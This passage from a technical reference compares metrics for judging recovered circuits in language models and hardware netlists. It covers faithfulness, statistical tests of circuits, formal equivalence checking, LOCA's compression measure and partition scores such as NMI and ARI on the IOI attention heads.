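One missing edge can cause such a failure. On a task where GPT-2 Small must choose a verb that agrees with the subject, EAP's circuits remained completely unfaithful until they had about 1,000 edges. They lacked the edge from the input to the first MLP layer, which most of the later computation depends on. Many of their heads also had no incoming edges, so Hanna and colleagues removed those heads before testing, which left nothing of the circuits with 100 and 200 edges.

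EAP-IG, which Hanna and colleagues introduced, gives that edge a high score. Across their tasks, its circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's. It was better than EAP at placing the few most important edges near the top, although its ranking of the edges as a whole was no more accurate.

Hanna and colleagues also ran circuits found for one task on the prompts of another. They expected each circuit to work on the other's task if the model uses the same mechanism for both tasks. Across all pairs of tasks, node overlap and faithfulness correlated at 0.86. Much of this correlation came from easy cases, where circuits with almost nothing in common failed on each other's tasks and nearly identical ones succeeded.

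Moderate node overlap was a poor predictor of how faithful one task's circuit would be on another task. The circuits for naming a capital's country and for naming a word's category had a node overlap of 0.58. The category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capital task, but the capital circuit had only 0.2 on the category task. Intersection over union is the same in both directions, so it cannot predict this difference. Hanna and colleagues tried recall, which can differ by direction, but it overestimated the similarity of other pairs.

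The category circuit was also much larger than the others, which probably helped it on several tasks. A cross-task faithfulness score should therefore come with the sizes of both circuits.

A high faithfulness score can also be hard to interpret. On the category task, a version of EAP-IG found a fully faithful circuit with 2,000 edges, while circuits based on exact edge patching scored lower. Hanna and colleagues warn that the EAP-IG circuit may have scored higher because it left out important heads with a negative effect.

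### Statistical tests of circuits

A faithfulness score alone does not tell readers how good is good enough. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, developed tests with a pass or fail result. Three of them describe an ideal circuit:

- Equivalence: the circuit and the model are about equally likely to outperform each other on a random prompt. The test allowed probabilities between 40% and 60%.
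- Independence: once researchers remove the circuit, the performance of what remains is statistically unrelated to the full model's performance.
- Minimality: removing any edge of the circuit matters more than removing an edge that they added at random.

To test minimality, Shi and colleagues add a random path to the circuit, remove one of the new edges, and record the change in performance. Repeating this gives the distribution of changes to expect from removing an unnecessary edge. They compare the change from removing each of the circuit's original edges with this distribution, and correct for testing many edges.

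They applied the tests to two compiled models and four circuits found in trained transformers. The induction circuit, which continues a repeated sequence, comes from a small model.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Tracr circuits | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Docstring | fail | fail | pass |
| IOI | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-Than | fail | fail | fail |

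A good circuit can fail the equivalence test because the test counts how often the circuit scores higher than the model and ignores by how much. A circuit that falls short of the model by 0.01 on every prompt fails, while one that is far too high on half the prompts and far too low on the rest passes. A circuit can also pass the equivalence or independence test only because there was too little data to detect a difference. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how often this happens.

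When Shi and colleagues tested minimality, they could remove about half the edges of the Greater-Than circuit and about a fifth of those in the IOI circuit with little effect on faithfulness. This is compatible with Wang and colleagues' finding that every head in the IOI circuit has a role, because Shi and colleagues tested the ACDC study's list of 1,041 edges instead of heads, and they did not remove other components first to expose redundancy.

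Two more flexible tests compare a circuit with random ones. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. However, a random circuit of that size usually lacks at least one edge that the task needs, so beating random circuits of equal size is a very easy test to pass.

The other flexible test is whether removing the circuit does more damage than removing a random one. All four circuits passed when the random edges came from outside the circuit. With resample ablation, however, removing the IOI or Greater-Than circuit did more damage than removing the entire model. This did not happen with zero ablation. Shi and colleagues conclude that damage from removal is not enough to judge a circuit.

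### Formal equivalence in hardware

Hardware reverse engineers can use formal equivalence checking instead of a sample of prompts. The checker either proves that two circuits give the same output for every input or returns an input on which they differ.

Equivalence checking has the greatest advantage over simulation for rare behaviour. Suppose a recovered circuit is wrong only when a 32-bit input equals one particular value. A million random tests have about a 0.02% chance of finding the error, while a completed equivalence check is certain to find it. The check doesn't average over inputs, so errors cannot cancel. It also gives no partial credit, so a circuit with one wrong output in four billion gets the same verdict as a useless one.

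For circuits with storage, the check can take two forms. A combinational check treats the stored bits as free inputs and compares only the logic between them. A sequential check starts both circuits from reset and compares their outputs over all later clock cycles.

Combinational and sequential checks can give different results when some stored values never occur. Take a three-bit register in which exactly one bit is always 1. An engineer can replace the third bit with "neither of the other two is 1" without changing the chip's behaviour. A combinational check rejects this change because the two versions differ when all three bits are 0, but a sequential check accepts it because the register never reaches that state.

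The value of an equivalence proof depends on the accuracy of the netlist it starts from. In *Verified Netlist-to-RTL Recovery with LLM Agents*, Efe, Uludag and Karpuzcu (2026) tested netlists with false gate-type labels. For one small design, random simulation left 379 possible interpretations of the labels. A recovered circuit can be provably equivalent to the netlist under any of these interpretations, including wrong ones.

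An analyst can also pass an equivalence check without understanding the netlist. A copy with the wires renamed passes, just as a whole language model is perfectly faithful to itself. Researchers who study circuits in language models deal with this by limiting the number of edges. That would not work for a netlist, because nearly every gate contributes to some output and the analyst wants to explain all of them.

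### LOCA's compression measure

Efe and colleagues add a requirement that the recovered description be shorter. Their method, LOCA, uses language models to rewrite a netlist as register-transfer-level (RTL) code, the form in which designers describe registers and operations on whole words. They measure compression by counting the Boolean operators AND, OR, XOR and NOT in the answer and in the netlist:

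R = 1 − (operators in the answer / operators in the netlist)

The 3-bit counter from the start of this reference has four such operators: one NOT, one AND and two XORs. A copy also has four, so R is 0%. Writing the counter as "count + 1" removes all of them, so R is 100%. If an answer uses addition for the two lower bits but keeps the AND and XOR for the highest, R is 50%.

A result counts as recovered, or "lifted", if a tool proves it equivalent to the netlist and R is above 60%. Under this rule, the half-rewritten counter fails even though it is correct. Neither condition requires the designer's code, so an analyst working on an unknown chip could use the same score.

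A description can get a high R without explaining what the circuit does. For example, a table that lists the counter's next value for each of its eight states contains no Boolean operators and gets an R of 100%, but it doesn't show that the circuit counts. Efe and colleagues recognise that tables and arithmetic can inflate R. In LOCA's proven answers, the number of table entries and similar constructs was at most 9% of the number of gates in the netlist. The language models also had no access to R or the threshold, so they could not optimise for either.

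A wasteful netlist could also raise R, because ordinary optimisation would remove many of its operators. To check this, Efe and colleagues ran conventional synthesis tools on five designs. The tools' smallest proven results had 2.3 to 9.9 times as many operators as the designer's code. The LOCA results they compared had at most 39% as many operators as the tools' did.

Each test paired a language model with a design, and a pair counted as recovered if at least one attempt succeeded. LOCA recovered 17 of 21 pairs, compared with 6 of 21 for prompts that gave the model the whole netlist. Counting any success tends to favour a method with more attempts, but the whole-netlist prompts had at least as many attempts as LOCA for every pair. Over all attempts, LOCA succeeded in 88 of 119 runs, and the standard whole-netlist prompt in 7 of 152.

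The size of LOCA's advantage over whole-netlist prompting depends heavily on the designs. The gap was smaller on five designs that were not used to develop LOCA, where LOCA succeeded in 80% to 93% of runs and whole-netlist prompting in 40% to 72%, depending on the language model.

The exact threshold mattered less. For any value of R from 30% to 80%, LOCA recovered 8 to 11 pairs that whole-netlist prompting did not. When Efe and colleagues counted every type of operator instead of only Boolean ones, the totals were 17 and 8.

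They also tested whether a higher R makes code easier to understand. They gave a language model 42 equivalent versions of one small design and asked 19 questions about its behaviour. Accuracy was 44% for versions with R below 20%, and 82% to 87% for those with R of 40% or more. The designer's own code scored 79%. On this design, compression improved accuracy up to an R of about 40% and made little difference beyond that. Some results below the 60% threshold may therefore be as useful to an analyst as those above it, though one design and one language model are too few to set a better threshold.

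## The same recovered circuits under every metric

A small invented model makes it possible to apply every kind of score to the same results. It has ten nodes, each of which gives 1 when active and 0 when ablated. The model computes

max(a₁, a₂) + b₁ + b₂

so with everything active it gives 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. Nodes a₁ and a₂ are duplicates, since either one alone supplies the first term. Nodes b₁ and b₂ each add 1 of their own, and the other six nodes do nothing. The reference circuit is the four working nodes, in the groups {a₁, a₂} and {b₁, b₂}.

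### Four results from a ten-node model

Suppose four methods return the following circuits. The last column gives the largest gap between circuit and model when the same nodes are removed from both.

| Result | Nodes returned | Precision | Recall | Value when run alone | Faithfulness | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing duplicate | a₁, b₁, b₂ | 3/3 = 1 | 3/4 = 0.75 | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | 3/3 = 1 | 1 |
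| Missing b₂ | a₁, a₂, b₁ | 3/3 = 1 | 3/4 = 0.75 | 1 + 1 + 0 = 2 | 2/3 = 0.67 | 1 |
| Idle extras | all four and two idle nodes | 4/6 = 0.67 | 4/4 = 1 | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | 3/3 = 1 | 0 |
| Wrong groups | {a₁, b₁} and {a₂, b₂} | 4/4 = 1 | 4/4 = 1 | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | 3/3 = 1 | 0 |

Precision and recall are the same for the circuit without a₂ and the circuit without b₂, although only the circuit without a₂ reproduces the model's answer. Faithfulness separates the two but gives the circuit without a₂ a perfect score, even though it lacks the duplicate. Removing a₁ from the model and this circuit reveals the omission, because the model still gives 3 using a₂, while the circuit drops to 2. The model and circuit differ after the removal of any of the four subsets of the circuit that contain a₁, and agree after the removal of any of the other four.

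The two idle nodes lower precision but don't affect the circuit's behavior. A minimality test detects them because removing an idle node has no effect, whichever other nodes are removed. Node a₁ passes the test because removing it does have an effect once a₂ is gone.

In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe the same situation in real transformer circuits. They call interchangeable inputs, such as a₁ and a₂, an OR gate, and inputs that contribute separately, such as b₁ and b₂, an ADDER gate. In an AND gate, every input is necessary. The smallest fully faithful circuit contains only one edge of each OR gate, so we should expect a search for small, faithful circuits to drop duplicates.

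Methods that ablate one component at a time do worse still, because they make a₁ and a₂ look as useless as the idle nodes. Chen and colleagues also run the test in reverse, starting with everything ablated and restoring one component. Restoring either a₁ or b₁ raises the value from 0 to 1. Components that matter only when restored belong to OR gates, and those that matter in both tests belong to ADDER gates. In the ten-node model, this rule recovers the two reference groups exactly.

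When Chen and colleagues combined both tests on the edges of GPT-2 Small, repeated runs became more alike. For IOI circuits with 1,000 edges, the average number of edges that differed between two runs fell by about 90 for Edge Pruning and 22 for ACDC. Faithfulness hardly changed, so reporting only faithfulness would have hidden the improvement. The sorting of edges into gates is less certain, because it depends on the two tests selecting circuits of matching size. If one test selects many more edges than the other, some ADDER edges will be misclassified as AND or OR edges.

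The wrongly grouped result has perfect overlap and behaviour scores because none of them uses the groups. Its contingency table is:

| | {a₁, b₁} | {a₂, b₂} |
|---|---|---|
| {a₁, a₂} | 1 | 1 |
| {b₁, b₂} | 1 | 1 |

Each overlap is exactly what chance would give, 4 × 1 / (2 × 2) = 1, and log₂ 1 = 0. Mutual information and NMI are therefore 0. For ARI, each partition has two pairs within groups out of six possible pairs, and the partitions share none:

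ARI = (0 − 2 × 2/6) / (2 − 2 × 2/6) = −0.67 / 1.33 = −0.5

A negative ARI means less agreement than chance. The minimum depends on the partitions, and *Minimum adjusted Rand index for two clusterings of a given size* (Chacón and Rastrojo, 2020) gives a formula for it. The worst division of these four nodes into two pairs scores −0.5. For the 12 flip-flops in three 4-bit registers, the worst division into three groups of four scores −0.15. A perfect score on the four nodes also means little, since a random split into two pairs is right one time in three.

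These figures cover only the four working nodes. If the six idle nodes count as a third group, which the method also gets right, the same result scores 0.71 on NMI and 0.81 on ARI.

### Which metric detects which failure

The table below extends the comparison to other failures and to netlists. "Partly" means the score falls only slightly, or only under some conditions. A dash means the failure can't occur, because methods that group or label every element leave nothing out.

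| Metric | Merged groups | Split groups | Missed duplicate | Idle extras | Wrong wiring | Wrong function | Missed rare class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purity | yes | no | – | – | no | no | partly |
| NMI | partly | partly | – | – | no | no | partly |
| ARI | yes | yes | – | – | no | no | partly |
| Label accuracy | no | no | – | – | no | yes | partly |
| Macro-F1 | no | no | – | – | no | yes | yes |
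| Node precision and recall | no | no | yes | yes | no | no | partly |
| Edge precision and recall | no | no | yes | yes | yes | no | partly |
| Faithfulness | no | no | no | no | partly | no | partly |
| Completeness | no | no | partly | no | partly | no | partly |
| Minimality | no | no | no | yes | partly | no | no |
| Formal equivalence | no | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes |

NMI is rated only "partly" for merges and splits. It stayed at 0.84 when DANA merged three registers in every round of DES, and singletons can score well. Faithfulness detects wrong wiring only if researchers ablate edges separately. Completeness detects a missed duplicate only when the removed set contains the copy that the circuit kept.

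Most scores fall by no more than the rare class's small share of the elements. Macro-F1 is the exception among the reference-based scores.

Hanna and colleagues suggest a weighted graph edit distance so that edge scores reflect each edge's importance. They encourage publishing circuits with a score for every edge, which this metric would require.

With a trustworthy reference, ARI, macro-F1 and edge precision and recall together cover every column. However, ARI requires a method to return groups, macro-F1 requires labels, and edge precision and recall require edges, and few methods return all three. For transformers, the wrong-function column is the hardest to cover, because proving formal equivalence is infeasible and most circuit discovery methods don't label what they find.

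### Partition scores on the IOI heads

Human analysts do label and group components. Wang and colleagues sorted the 26 heads of the IOI circuit into seven classes, which could serve as a reference partition. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, used 18 of these heads in six classes, leaving out the backup name movers:

- four S-inhibition heads, which steer the name movers away from the repeated name
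- four induction heads and three duplicate-token heads, which help detect the repetition
- two previous-token heads, which supply the induction heads
- three name movers and two negative name movers

Haklay and colleagues compare groupings with these classes by pairing each recovered group with at most one class, choosing the pairs that match the most heads. A head matches if its group is paired with its class, and the score is the share of heads that match. The table shows this score, NMI and ARI for some simple groupings of the 18 heads.

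| Grouping | NMI | ARI | Matched heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every head alone | 0.76 | 0 | 6/18 = 0.33 |
| One group | 0 | 0 | 4/18 = 0.22 |
| By token position only | 0.71 | 0.40 | 10/18 = 0.56 |
| Name movers merged with negative name movers | 0.94 | 0.85 | 16/18 = 0.89 |

NMI is again high for a grouping that contains no information. The matching score handles singletons better, but it isn't corrected for chance and doesn't fall to 0 for either trivial grouping. Its advantage is that it is easy to interpret, since a score of 0.89 means that 16 of 18 heads are in the right place. *A close-up comparison of the misclassification error distance* (2019) notes that ARI can't be interpreted this way once it is corrected for chance. An ARI of 0.82 for one pair of partitions need not mean better agreement than 0.73 for another, because the chance levels may differ.

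The token-position row matters because Haklay and colleagues group heads separately at each position. The IOI heads work at three positions in the sentence, and knowing these positions is enough to match 10 of the 18 heads, a score of 0.56. A method's score should therefore be compared with this baseline.

The last row merges heads that push the answer in opposite directions, arguably the most misleading merge possible in this circuit. All three scores stay high because the merge affects only five heads.

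Including the rest of the model in the score would hide much larger errors. Suppose a method finds all 26 heads of the full circuit but puts them in one group, and the other 118 heads of GPT-2 Small form a second group. Compared with Wang and colleagues' seven classes plus one class for everything else, this result scores 0.74 on NMI and 0.94 on ARI. On the 26 heads alone, both scores are 0. Partition scores for a transformer circuit should therefore cover only the circuit's components, and separate precision and recall scores should show whether the method found them.

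### How studies have scored groups of components

Haklay and colleagues tested whether a language model could reproduce human groupings of components in six circuits, including two for IOI. An agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 ran experiments on each component and described its role. The model then grouped components with similar descriptions. The team compared 15 of these groupings per circuit with the published classes. The agent's groupings were fairly close to the classes but usually didn't match them perfectly, and the agent did no better overall than a single prompt containing ready-made experimental results.

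Agreement with the published classes is hard to interpret here because Claude could list the IOI heads and their roles from memory. The classes may also be wrong. In a circuit that tracks which object is in which box, the original analysis described 40 heads as fetching the correct object. Haklay and colleagues checked them on 500 examples and found that one attended most to the correct object only 2% of the time.

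They therefore added a score that needs no reference. They swap the weights of two heads and measure how much the model's predictions change, assuming that heads with the same function are interchangeable. The silhouette score then measures how much closer each head is to its own group than to the nearest other group, on a scale from −1 to 1.

| Circuit | Random groups | Published classes | Agent's groups, average | Rank correlation with matching score |
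|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 Small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.74 |
| IOI, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.51 |
| Colored objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.32 |
| Entity tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | 0.38 |

The published classes score higher than random groups in every case, which is some evidence that they reflect real differences between heads. But the silhouette for colored objects is only 0.02, barely distinguishable from having no groups. The near-zero correlation on Pythia shows that more coherent groups are not necessarily closer to the published ones.

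In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) group smaller units, MLP neurons, by which input words activate them and which outputs they promote. They say it is unclear in advance what makes a good group, so they score three properties: silhouette, evenness of group sizes, and the share of within-group pairs whose effects on the output are entirely opposed. With 64 groups, the method with the highest silhouette (0.27) had 5.2% opposed pairs. The method they adopted had a silhouette of 0.19 and almost no opposed pairs. The third score would detect the merge of name movers with negative name movers, which barely changes NMI and ARI.

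In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) had human groupings for 15 graphs of model features but didn't measure agreement between partitions. They tested whether a language model could use a group's description to pick out the one feature in ten that belonged to the group. The model succeeded 67% of the time for human groups and 81% for automatic groups of similar size. When it had to pick out text that activates the group, it succeeded 82% of the time for both kinds of group.

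The 14-point advantage may come partly from the test, because the automatic method formed its groups from the same feature descriptions that the test uses. The wrong options also came only from ungrouped features, so if a method merged two groups, a description broad enough to cover both could still score well, even though ARI against the human groups would fall.

Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, do use ARI, but on skills instead of components. They had ChatGPT list the skills needed for questions in 174 datasets, then pruned Llama-family models separately for each dataset to see which weight matrices that dataset depends on. They linked two skills if both relied on the same matrices. The resulting groups of skills did not closely match standard categories such as memory and language, and ARI did not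 improve at any level of pruning. This comparison tests whether related skills share parts of the model, but it can't show whether the groups of weight matrices are correct, because there was no reference for those.

Two reasonable ways of grouping heads can disagree, much as repeated runs of ACDC do. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) grouped 20 selected heads in each of 17 models, once by similarity to fixed attention templates and once by clustering. For the groups associated with repetition and novelty, the average overlap between the two methods was about 0.74, and each group had the same members under both methods in only four models.

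### Shared components and changing roles

A partition also assumes that the components form distinct groups, which they may not. *Pruning as a Lens* (2026) found only weakly separated groups of heads in vision transformers, with no number of groups clearly best. By contrast, *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) found that the two induction heads in a small language model separated clearly from the rest of their layer under every clustering method tried. Where groups are weakly separated, NMI and ARI penalise a method for placing an uncertain boundary differently from the reference.

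Some heads belong to several groups. In the entity-tracking circuit, head 11.23 appears in three of the four published classes and head 12.23 in two, so the stated size of 64 heads includes only 61 distinct heads. Scoring against this reference therefore requires one of the metrics for overlapping groups. If a head plays its roles at different token positions, researchers could instead treat the head at each position as a separate element, which would restore a partition.

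A head's role can also depend on the task, so a single set of labels for the whole model would be wrong for some tasks. In Haklay and colleagues' lists for GPT-2 Small, head 9.9 moves names in IOI and letters in the acronym task. Head 5.8 is an induction head in IOI, but in the acronym task it carries information between words and letters. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 are induction heads in IOI and identify the starting year in Greater-Than.

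The groups are more stable across tasks than the labels. Four of the 18 IOI heads also appear in the acronym circuit. In both circuits, heads 2.2 and 4.11 share one group, 9.9 is in a second, and 5.8 is in a third, so ARI on the shared heads is 1. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 are grouped together in both IOI and Greater-Than. There is very little evidence for this stability, because only these two pairs of heads are grouped together in more than one task.

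*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) gives a larger example, comparing the features a model uses to name the capital of the state containing Dallas with those it uses for Oakland. Of the features present in both cases, 29 had different group names, and the paper considers 27 of these changes appropriate. Of the 25 changes it itemises, 15 were from "Say (Austin)" to "Say (Sacramento)", four were from "Texas" to "California", and the rest followed the same pattern. A label score that used the Dallas names as its reference would count all 25 as errors. NMI and ARI would both be 1 on these features, because the names changed but the same features stayed grouped together.
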